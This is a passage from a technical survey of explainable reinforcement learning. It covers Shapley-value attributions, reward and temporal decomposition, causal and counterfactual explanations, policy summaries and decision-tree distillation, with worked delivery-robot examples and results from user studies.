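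φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out i. In other words, one reveals the features in a random order, notes how much the result changes when i appears, and averages over all orders. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates this with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law and none can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit.

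The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these four conditions. The credits add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none. Features that always make the same difference get the same credit, and a feature that never makes a difference gets none. If two games are combined, each feature's credits from them combine in the same way.

These conditions don't specify what an agent does when a feature is "unknown", and that choice can change which features get credit. Suppose half of the robot's trips have a wet floor with a sign and half have neither. The network responds only to the sign, going up when it sees one and right otherwise. One approach averages over the states the robot visits that match the known features. Since water and sign always occur together, knowing either one raises the probability of going up from 0.5 to 1, and each gets a credit of 0.25.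 The other approach fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones. Knowing only the water then leaves the probability at 0.5, so the sign gets a credit of 0.5 and the water gets none.

Both calculations are correct. The first shows which information is enough to predict the action, and the second shows what the network responds to. The *Theoretical Framework* prefers the first because the second tests the network on situations that may be impossible. However, a supervisor who worries about a wet floor without a sign needs to know how the network would respond to that untried situation.

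### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), defines v(C) differently for each thing it explains. For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of the action when the agent knows only the features in C. For the outcome, it is the expected return if the agent knows only these features whenever it is in the state in question and all features everywhere else. For the prediction, it is the average estimated return over the states that match the known features.

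A small example shows why the difference matters. A goal lies to the left or right with equal chance, and the agent can see which. It also sees the colour of the wall, which is irrelevant. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, while going the wrong way gives no reward and ends the trip. The trained agent always goes the right way. On this trip, the goal is on the left.

| What v measures | Both known | Only side known | Only colour known | Neither known | Credit for side | Credit for colour |
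|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of going left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outcome: expected return | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without knowing which side the goal is on, the agent can only guess, and it succeeds half the time. The side therefore gets a credit of ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5 for the outcome. The prediction is always 1, because the trained agent reaches the goal on either side. Hiding the side doesn't change the prediction, so the side gets no credit for it, even though the agent needs to know the side to reach the goal reliably.

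Several earlier studies applied Shapley values directly to an agent's value function, which estimates the return from each state. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that this does not explain performance, because the value function estimates the return of an agent that sees every feature. Hiding a feature from the value function doesn't hide it from the agent, so the calculation leaves out the mistakes the agent would make without that feature.

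The method can also credit a feature that the agent doesn't need. In one of their grid worlds, the best move is north from every square, so the agent needs no information about its position. The return is 8 from the two squares further from the goals and 9 from the two nearer ones. With the position unknown, the predicted return is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the further row lowers the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a credit of −0.5, even though knowing it changes neither the agent's move nor its return.

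A feature can also affect an agent's behaviour without affecting the outcome. If a driver turns left because of a road sign, but both roads are equally short, the sign affects the turn but not the arrival time. A developer who wants to know which sensor to improve needs an explanation of the outcome. In a game of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, this type of explanation singled out one opened square, because many squares revealed where the first mine was but only this one revealed where the second was.

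### The cost of exact values, and a way round it

An exact calculation has to cover every subset of features and average over the states for each one. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, or 65,536 for the Minesweeper board and about 69 billion for 36 features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that replaces both steps with neural networks.

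To explain behaviour, one network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from states with some features masked. The visible features don't fully determine these probabilities, so the network learns their average, which is the v(C) in the formula. A second network assigns a credit to each feature of a state. It is trained so that, for any subset C, the credits of the features in C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅), where ∅ means that no feature is known. Once trained, it can explain a new state in a single step. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the agent's return when some features are hidden from it in one particular state.

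Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values, each network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. The typical error was therefore less than 0.1, which is small but could change the order of two features with similar credits. Errors in the first network also made the later ones less accurate.

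In larger versions, with 24 to 36 features, explaining behaviour took about two million training updates at every size, although the number of states grew from at least 43 million to at least 280 billion. Nobody can compute the exact values at that size, so the low training error shows only that the second network matches the first, which may be wrong. A variant that replaces the first network with single sampled states halved the training time and, in the small game, was as accurate as training on exact values of v(C).

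### What a correct attribution leaves out

Even exact credits need interpretation, and a better formula does not prevent mistakes in interpreting them. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why a simulated taxi's vertical position contributed more to its performance than its horizontal position. The *Theoretical Framework* later reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. Their reasoning was partly right, but it considered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over, so it seemed to fit the swapped values. Atrey and colleagues had found the same weakness in interpretations of saliency maps.

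The remedy is also the same. In Minesweeper, some unopened squares with mines had negative credits for the outcome. This suggested that seeing such a square makes the agent more likely to open it. The researchers confirmed this by computing the credits for that action.

Averaging the credits for single states does not explain the whole policy either, because a feature's average credit for an action over all the states the agent visits is always zero. In the left-or-right example, the goal's side gets +0.5 for going left when the goal is on the left and −0.5 when it is on the right. Other ways of combining credits may work better. For example, *ReShap* (2026) uses the Shapley values of a trained policy to build a simpler policy that people can interpret.

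A more basic limit is that an attribution identifies features of the present state but not the consequences that make them matter. Consider a second delivery robot that never falls but loses 4.6 points whenever it enters the wet square, because its designer wants to keep the wheels clean. Going right is then worth −1 − 4.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3.4, the same as for the robot that risks a fall. The two robots have the same Q-values at the start, both with and without the water, so SARFA gives the water a score of 0.85 for both. The score therefore doesn't show whether a robot avoids the water because it might fall or because its wheels would get dirty, a difference that would matter to someone standing nearby.

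## How can an explanation show what an action leads to?

To distinguish the robot that might fall on the wet square from the one that would only get its wheels dirty, an explanation has to describe the consequences each robot expects. Among methods that explain an action by its expected outcome, Saulières counted 16 that describe future states and 10 that describe future rewards.

### Splitting the return by type of reward

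In reward decomposition, the designer keeps a separate account for each type of reward c, for instance one for deliveries and one for falls, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. These parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

For the two robots at the starting square, the parts are as follows.

| Action | Moves | Falls | Dirty wheels | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
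| Up, either robot | −2.71 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 4.58 |
| Right, robot that may fall | −0.8 | −3 | 0 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Right, robot that keeps its wheels clean | −1 | 0 | −4.6 | 9 | 3.4 |

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) compares two actions by subtracting each part of one action's expected reward from the matching part of the other's. For the robot that may fall, going up scores 3 higher on falls and 0.09 higher on delivery, but 1.91 lower on moves.

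This list gets long when there are many types of reward. An agent for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the preference. Suppose a delivery van's software prefers the ring road to a shortcut through town. The ring road is ahead by 5 on safety and by 1 on speed, but behind by 2 on fuel and by 1 on comfort. Its total disadvantage is

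d = 2 + 1 = 3

The positive half of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that add up to more than d. Safety alone is enough, because its advantage of 5 exceeds d = 3. The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why those advantages were needed. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that add up to more than a threshold v, which is the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ minus the smallest one. Here v = 5 − 5 = 0, so one disadvantage is enough, and MSX⁻ contains the larger one, fuel. The resulting explanation is that the ring road's greater safety outweighs the extra fuel.

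If the lead on safety were only 2.5, the ring road would still score half a point higher. But safety alone would no longer exceed 3, so MSX⁺ would have to include speed as well. The threshold v would then rise to 2.5, so MSX⁻ would have to include both fuel and comfort. The method can't shorten the list of reasons when the decision is this close.

### Why every part must describe the same future

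Each part has to estimate what the agent will actually do next, which is easy to get wrong. A robot at a fork, for example, can go left to deliver a parcel, worth 10 delivery points, or right to reach a charger, worth 8 battery points. Either move ends the trip. The robot can also wait, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose we calculate each part's value as if the robot will later do whatever is best for that part alone. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 for delivery and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the battery. These values add up to 16.2, although they depend on two futures that cannot both happen. Because 16.2 is more than the 10 for going left, the robot waits forever.

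The remedy is to first find the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state, and then update every part as if the robot will take that action:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ Q_c(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

In the example, a⁺ is left, so waiting is worth 9 for delivery and 0 for the battery, and the robot goes left at once. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this method decomposed reward Q-learning. They prove that it converges to the best policy and to the correct parts when the agent stores its values in a table.

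They compared it with an earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, in which each part is calculated as if the agent will do what is best for that part. In a small grid world with treasure, gold and cliffs, the earlier method produced an agent that stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Inspecting the parts showed that the gold part was calculated as if the agent would still fetch some gold, and the treasure part as if it would still take the treasure, which ends the game.

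A different mismatch appears when the parts describe how the agent behaved in training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) used an agent that had learned the value of its exploratory behaviour, which included random attacks on friendly units. The agent stopped exploring after training, but its reward bars, a chart of the parts for each action, still predicted heavy damage to friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. Eight of the 124 people in the study noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars.

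Developers can use the parts to find faults. In a lunar landing simulator, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the penalty for crashing had little influence on their agents' decisions, even close to the ground. The decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, extra points that designers add to speed up learning, for example for getting closer to the landing pad. In another agent, some parts that could only bring penalties had large positive values, which led the researchers to a fault in the training procedure that amplified early mistakes. These are case studies by the experts who built the agents. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to actor-critic methods, where one network picks actions and another estimates their value, and also presents it as a tool for designers.

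### Splitting the return by time

A Q-value also hides when the rewards will arrive. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, point out that value functions compress the rewards of many possible trips over an unlimited future. Their own method explains an action by its sequence of expected future outcomes. Temporal reward decomposition, a method from Towers and colleagues, does this for rewards. It estimates each term of the return separately:

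Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + …

For the robot that may fall, going up has the terms −1, −0.9, −0.81 and +7.29, and going right has −3.8 and +7.2. A supervisor who might recall the robot after two moves can see that the dry route will have earned no positive reward by then. For the robot that wants clean wheels, going right has the terms −5.6 and +9. The timing therefore also distinguishes the two robots, though less clearly than the types of reward do.

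A developer can check the terms against the map. If they predict the delivery on the robot's second move when the door is four moves away, the estimate is wrong, even if the total looks reasonable.

Each term is still an average. On the first move, the robot loses either 1 point or 15, never 3.8. A small loss that is certain and a large loss that is rare can have the same expected value at the same step. Splitting each step by type of reward as well would show that −3 of the −3.8 comes from falls, but not how likely a fall is.

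### Tracing the chain of causes

Rewards give little information about how an action leads to them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) answers "why" and "why not" questions with an action influence model, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others and under which action. The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which helps the agent build up its army, which lets it destroy enemy units and buildings.

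The researchers draw the arrows by hand. The model then learns how strong each effect is from the agent's recorded experience, using a separate equation for each action that changes a variable.

The program explains why the agent built a depot by following the arrows from that action to the rewards. A complete answer would list every variable along the way. The shorter version keeps only the action's first effect, the variables just before the final goal, and the goal itself.

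To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program must also use its equations to simulate the conditions in which barracks would be the best choice, then compare them with the present. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and the simulated conditions include three. The answer includes only this difference and the goal: the agent wants more depots because it aims to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

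Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict an agent's next action. Simple linear equations predicted it correctly 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. The best version reached 72.1% in a lunar landing task, and no version exceeded 57% in a walking task with continuous actions. Even the StarCraft II result doesn't show that the agent's network uses the relationships in the graph to choose actions, because the graph mostly describes how the game works.

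The user study had 120 participants in four equal groups. One group watched the game without explanations. Another saw explanations that named a relevant variable the action was likely to increase. The other two groups saw causal explanations, one in the standard form and the other in a more detailed form. After watching five clips and asking questions about them, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They got two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know", so always choosing "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

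The average was 8.53 without explanations, 8.97 with relevant variables, 10.20 with detailed causal explanations and 10.90 with standard ones. The standard explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed ones did not differ significantly from either. Participants did slightly worse on the four clips that required them to combine chains they had seen separately.

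The explanations had no significant effect on people's trust in the agent, including their confidence in it and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent to develop trust, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player. In the second case, understanding the agent better would give people no reason to trust it more.

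The follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), collected 240 explanations that 30 people wrote of agents' behaviour, and found that they mostly referred to a future action that depended on the present one. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a courier goes to the customer's office because this makes it possible to use the north entrance, which leads to the customer. The paper adds such chains to the causal model by training a network to predict the later action. In a study with 90 people and three scenarios, this version's explanations did better than two simpler kinds.

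### If the situation had been different

A counterfactual explanation compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. One kind identifies a change to the state that would have made the agent act differently. If the floor had been damp, with a 10% risk of falling, the delivery robot would have crossed it, because going right would have been worth 5.7 and going up 4.58. The robot goes up instead when the risk exceeds about 15%.

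The search is trivial when there is only one number to vary. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try it on a harder case, a simulated bike-sharing scheme. Self-adaptive systems change their own behaviour as conditions change. In this one, an agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations. The state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The paper's software library, EARL, contains four methods for finding a similar state in which the agent would choose a different action.

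One of them, GANterfactual-RL, trains a network to generate such states from recorded data. Training takes around 16 hours, but each explanation then takes less than a millisecond. However, 18% of its states broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The other three methods search through states that the agent could reach from its present situation, or could have reached from an earlier one. All of their states obeyed the rules, but finding each one took 35 to 191 seconds on average.

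The number of features changed may be a bigger problem than speed. The method that changed the fewest still changed 31% of them, or about 12 of the 38, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. A depot manager can hardly tell from a list of 12 differences which one mattered. The test also accepted any change in the agent's action, so a state in which the agent moved six bikes instead of seven would count. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, which they list as a limitation.

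The reverse approach is to look for changes that would have made no difference. For example, the robot would still have gone round even if the risk of falling had been 16%. In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024) call this a semifactual explanation and distinguish past changes from future ones. A farmer might learn that more rain last month would not have increased the yield, or that more watering next month will not increase it. Their user study suggests that such explanations may help people understand an agent, but leaves open whether the explanations improve performance on a task.

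### If the agent had done something else

Another kind of counterfactual keeps the state and changes the action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this in a driving simulator with a method called COViz. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its normal policy for seven steps. A video shows this alternative beside what the agent actually did.

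Among the many states in a recording, the method picks those where the choice mattered most. It measures this by the difference between the estimated values of the two states that the car ends up in:

importance = |V(s after the chosen action) − V(s after the alternative)|

The agent often undoes a single forced action almost immediately. If it is forced to move left, it then moves right, and the two videos look nearly the same. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of alternative actions instead.

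The method also runs each alternative only once, so chance can make the result misleading. With the delivery robot, four out of five such videos would show it crossing the wet floor safely and arriving two moves early, which would make the detour look like a mistake. A viewer would need to see many runs, or their average, to understand why the robot avoids the water.

### If a few steps had been different

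When a long treatment fails, considering a change to just one action may not be enough to explain why. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) looks for the best alternative sequence that differs from the real one in at most k actions. This explains the outcome more than the choice, since it shows what would have helped rather than why the doctor or agent acted as they did.

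The method has to make an assumption about luck. Suppose treatments A and B each help half of all patients, and a patient who received A did not improve. B would also have failed if both treatments help the same people, but it would have worked if they help opposite halves. Both cases fit the same success rates, so data in which each patient receives only one treatment cannot show whether B would have helped this patient.

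Tsirtsis and colleagues settle it with the Gumbel-Max model, which determines the next state as follows:

next state = the s′ with the highest log P(s′ | s, a) + U(s′)

Each possible next state has its own random number U(s′), which represents the luck of that step. The method infers plausible values of U from what actually happened and keeps them when it changes the action. The outcome that occurred will then occur again unless the new action makes it less likely relative to the other outcomes.

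In the example, the model implies that B would also have failed. If B helped 80% of patients, this patient would have a 60% chance of improving with it under the model, because the model treats A's failure as a sign of bad luck that would also affect B. Treating the two responses as unrelated would give 80%. The calculation depends on an assumption about how the responses are related, and nothing in the data confirms it.

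The rest is a calculation backwards from the last step. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s, with at most c changes left. At each step, one can keep the real action a or use up one change on a different action a′:

keep = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c)

change = max over a′ of [R(s, a′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a′) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)]

h(s, r, c) is the larger of the two. The probabilities P already include what the method has inferred about luck at that step.

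Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to records of 73 people who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five severity levels, and the action was the theme of a weekly session, chosen from 11. With three changes allowed, the expected gain exceeded 3% for only a fifth of patients. The researchers infer that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect.

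The gain for one patient was 9.5%. The method mostly replaced sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, starting when the depression had begun to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible. But five levels of severity leave out much of what a therapist sees, and therapists may have chosen a theme for reasons missing from the records. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that how useful the explanations are depends heavily on their causal model, and suggest testing the explanations with the therapists.

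Counting changed actions makes less sense for a dose that can vary slightly at every step. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much each action changes relative to its original size:

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

Here δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method trains a new policy to earn a high total reward while keeping D low. It can also leave some decisions fixed, such as a prescribed insulin dose whenever blood sugar falls below a certain level. In one example with a simulated diabetes patient, slightly different doses over an hour raised the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7.

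This method reruns the simulator from the same starting state, so it makes no assumption about chance. This makes it easier to apply, but it no longer shows what would have happened on that particular occasion. In a lunar landing task, it found a better run for 81% of the test cases, but rerunning the original policy also found one for 61%. A better run is therefore weak evidence that the changed actions caused the improvement.

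### What people learned from the explanations

Besides the StarCraft II study, three papers tested explanations of this kind on people without expertise in AI.

| Study | People | What they saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither | Only the group with both described the agent significantly better than the group with neither |
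| Septon and colleagues, driving | 127 | Important or typical states, with or without reward bars | Bars helped; the choice of states made no significant difference |
| Septon and colleagues, Pacman | 159 | The same four combinations | Bars helped; important states also helped people who had no bars |
| Amitai and colleagues, separate groups | 115 | Summary only, alternative outcomes, reward bars, or outcomes and bars | 31%, 42%, 45% and 64% correct |
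| Amitai and colleagues, same people throughout | 49 | Alternative outcomes, reward bars, or outcomes and bars | 40%, 48% and 63% correct |

Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which an agent chose one of four targets at each of 14 decisions. Participants predicted each choice, then saw what the agent did and the explanation for their group. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. Across the groups, people who had seen reward bars gave better descriptions than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

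People also learned different things from the bars and the maps. Most of those who mentioned that the agent maximised its score had seen the bars, while most of those who noticed that it behaved differently when about to die had seen the maps.

Their predictions were much less consistent than their descriptions. Being able to describe the agent in general did not reliably help people predict its next move, and none of the groups improved with practice. At one decision, everyone who had only the reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health mattered. At three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. The group with both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

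Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. Some participants saw a policy summary, which shows the agent in selected important states, and others saw states it met often. Adding the policy summary to the reward decomposition bars gave no significant overall benefit, though it seemed to help when an agent's preferences were close. For one driving agent, 55% of answers were correct with the bars and the summary, 44% with the bars and frequent states, and 26% or less without the bars.

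Septon and colleagues recognise that the task favoured the bars, because participants asked about an agent's preferences could almost read the answer from a chart of its expected rewards. In the Pacman study, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. The groups without bars watched videos, while those with bars saw still images, so the format changed along with the explanation.

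Septon and colleagues trained their agents with the Hybrid Reward Architecture, which estimates each part of the reward as if the agent would go on to act best for that part alone. The bars faithfully showed the numbers that the agent added up to make its choice, but those numbers may have been wrong about what would happen next. Such errors matter little if people only have to identify the agent's preferences, but they would matter to a supervisor deciding whether to stop the car.

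In both of Amitai and colleagues' studies, people did best when they saw the reward bars together with videos of the alternative outcomes. The bars show what the agent expects from each action and the videos show what each action leads to, so one can help people interpret the other. There was no significant difference between bars alone and videos alone. In the second study, people always saw the combination last, so practice may have improved their results, but in the first study each person saw only one kind of explanation and the result was almost the same.

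Even with both explanations, people got more than a third of the answers wrong. Of the 49 people who tried all three versions, 26 ranked the combination last, and one called it too confusing.

### What someone has to supply first

All these methods need information that a trained agent doesn't automatically provide. Reward decomposition works only if the reward consists of parts that mean something to the recipient. The delivery robot's reward does, but a single thumbs-up at the end of a task has no such parts. The agent usually also has to learn the parts during training. This seems to reduce performance only slightly. Septon and colleagues found that their driving agent learned about as well with separate parts as without them.

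Action influence models need a causal graph. Madumal and colleagues argue that drawing the graph's arrows is much easier than modelling the whole environment, and that data can help test the arrows. This is plausible with nine variables, but for an agent that steers by camera, someone would first have to decide what the variables are. If an arrow is missing, every explanation that should mention that cause will omit it, and users will have no way to notice. Amitai and colleagues left causal explanations out of their comparison because they require the additional information in such a graph.

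The methods that trace what alternative actions lead to need a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this function to the bike-sharing environment themselves. GANterfactual-RL needs no such simulator because it learns from recorded data, but it produced stations with impossible numbers of bikes. Tsirtsis and colleagues use records of real treatment instead of a simulator, but they need a small set of states and actions, estimates of the transition probabilities, and the assumption about luck.

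Developers can meet these demands most easily because they often wrote the reward and trained the agent in a simulator, so they can check an explanation by changing the reward or repeating a run many times. Nobody can restore the earlier state after a robot has acted in a real building or a language-model agent has emailed a customer. An explanation of what another action would have led to then depends on a model of the building or the customer, and any error in that model carries over into the explanation.

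## How can a person come to understand a whole policy?

A supervisor who needs a global explanation of a delivery robot's policy cannot watch the robot in every state, and a long recording would mostly show empty pavement. So researchers have tried to condense policies into short videos, decision trees and written descriptions.

### Choosing the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that picks short clips from an agent's simulated runs. It rates each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

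I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose a delivery robot meets these four states, in this order.

| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pavement | Straight on 8, left 7.6, right 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Beside a charger, battery low | Charge 6, wait 1, drive on −3 | 9 | 5 |
| Kerb, cyclist coming | Wait 7, turn back 5, cross −11 | 18 | 2 |
| Kerb, van coming | Wait 7, turn back 5, cross −13 | 20 | 2 |

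If the video has room for two clips, the pavement and charger clips go in first. The cyclist clip scores 18, which is higher than the lowest score in the video, so it replaces the pavement clip. The van clip then replaces the charger clip, leaving a video that shows two similar kerbs and nothing about charging.

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this by comparing each new state only with the most similar one already in the video. The cyclist state replaces the pavement state and is then replaced by the van state, while the charger state stays in the video.

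Amir and Amir tested both versions of HIGHLIGHTS on agents that had trained on Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 or 2,000 rounds. Each video had five clips of 40 steps, taken from 50 simulated games. Participants saw videos of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first study, with 40 people, they picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or the opening of the game. The opening misled them when they compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early. In the second study, with 48 people, the diverse version did better than the basic one on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents.

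People's confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy in either study. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short video is enough because they don't know what it omits.

The importance measure has problems too. A robot on a bridge could always drive off the edge, so the measure would count every moment on the bridge as important, even if the robot would never consider it. Some later work uses the gap between the best and second-best actions instead, which puts the charger first in the table. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that in a small version of Pac-Man the original measure favours states right beside the food, where Pac-Man hardly needs guidance. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds other criteria for choosing clips, but reports that viewers sometimes can't tell which part of the behaviour a clip is meant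 to show.

A more serious problem is that the Q-values are the agent's own estimates. A robot that never learned that vans are dangerous will give crossing and waiting similar values, so the kerb gets a low score and is left out of the video, even though it is what the supervisor most needs to see. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance ratings of several agents.

### Comparing two agents

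Separate videos can also fail to show how two agents differ, because good agents often do the same thing in the most important states. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) look for disagreements instead. Their program runs one agent and checks at each step what the other would do. When their actions differ, the second agent continues for a few steps before the simulation returns to the first. The program selects the disagreements whose continuations end in states with very different values, and the video shows both continuations at once.

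In a study with 74 people, the agents played Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 on average and the other two 50,000 to 55,000. People who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS videos struggled to identify the better agent. Some found the best agent indecisive, probably because of one clip in which it hopped between logs. People who saw the agents' disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs of agents.

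In a second study, 45 people compared driving agents and judged, for example, which one gave more priority to keeping its distance. The disagreements gave a significant advantage for only one pair of agents. That advantage arose mostly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one agent happened to show it in the bottom lane, the lane another agent preferred. Such coincidences are hard to avoid with only five clips.

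### Examples from which people can work out the rest

Another approach treats the viewer as a learner and chooses the examples that would best help that learner reconstruct the policy. The choice depends on how the viewer generalises, and *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compares two possibilities.

In the first, the viewer works out what the agent wants and then predicts which action would achieve it. This is known as inverse reinforcement learning. Take the robot on six squares, and suppose the viewer knows all its rewards except the penalty F for a fall. Crossing the wet square is then worth

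0.8 × 8 − 0.2F = 6.4 − 0.2F

If the robot takes a four-move dry route, worth 4.58, instead of crossing the water, the penalty F must be more than 9.1. If it crosses the water when the dry route takes six moves, worth 1.81, F must be less than about 23. Together, these examples show that F is between 9.1 and about 23, and a second clip of the four-move detour would not narrow that range. The algorithm that Lage and colleagues used for such viewers similarly chooses runs that rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

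The second possibility is imitation learning, in which the viewer finds the most similar example and copies its action without thinking about goals. For these viewers, the algorithm chooses the examples that most reduce the number of wrong predictions in all the other states.

In simulations, reconstruction usually worked best when the examples suited the way the learner generalised. Next, 147 people predicted an agent's actions in one of two tasks. In the first, the agent chose between four drug combinations for simulated HIV patients. In this task, 78% of participants said they had looked for similar cases, and only one described inferring a goal. Participants predicted 45% of actions correctly with examples chosen for imitation and 33% with examples chosen for goal inference, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

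In the second task, the agent moved across a grid of coloured squares, and participants did about equally well with the two kinds of example, at 38% and 37%. People who described inferring a goal got 66% right, while those who described copying similar cases got 27%. But the groups were small (20 and 11 people), and people chose their own approach, so those who looked for a goal may have been better at such puzzles anyway. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only colour mattered. A designer who picks examples for one kind of viewer can therefore be wrong about both how people generalise and which features they notice.

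### Turning the network into a decision tree

A decision tree gives a rule for every state, so the viewer doesn't have to generalise. For example, the robot waits if the road is busy, and otherwise charges if its battery is low. In policy distillation, a simple model such as a tree learns to copy a trained network.

If the tree is trained only on the network's own trips, its first mistake may take the robot somewhere the network never went, where the tree has no examples to follow. A method called DAgger therefore lets the tree control the robot, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and adds those states and actions to the training data.

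VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), also takes account of how much each mistake costs. The network drives first, and the program records the states along with the network's actions and Q-values. It then draws training examples from this record, choosing each state with a probability proportional to

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

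and fits a tree to them. Next the tree drives, the network labels the new states, and the program draws examples from the enlarged record to fit another tree. After several rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. For a network that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, this weight is the same as the importance measure in HIGHLIGHTS.

The four states from the first example show why the weight matters. Suppose a record of 100 states contains 90 of empty pavement, 6 beside a charger, 2 with a cyclist and 2 with a van. The loss is the sum, over all 100 states, of the Q-value of the network's action minus the Q-value of the tree's action.

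| Tree | Agreement with the network | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses in front of every cyclist and van | 96% | 76 |
| Turns left in 20 of the 90 pavement states | 80% | 8 |

Ordinary training would select the first tree because it makes fewer mistakes. VIPER's weights raise the four traffic states from 4% of the training examples to about 43%. The first tree is then wrong on 43% of the examples and the second on about 6%, so training selects the second tree, which stops for traffic.

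Lage and colleagues found a similar gap in their HIV simulation, where one reconstruction predicted few of the agent's actions correctly but achieved nearly the same value. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of how well a tree or a person has captured a policy, unless it accounts for how much each disagreement reduces the value.

If the tree replaces the network and drives the robot itself, its rules are faithful because they determine what the robot does. Bastani and colleagues also proved properties of their trees, such as that one never loses a toy version of Pong. A tree that only describes the network may still match its actions for the wrong reason, as with the water and the yellow sign. The tree also has to be small enough to read, and a small tree may be too crude to copy a complicated policy.

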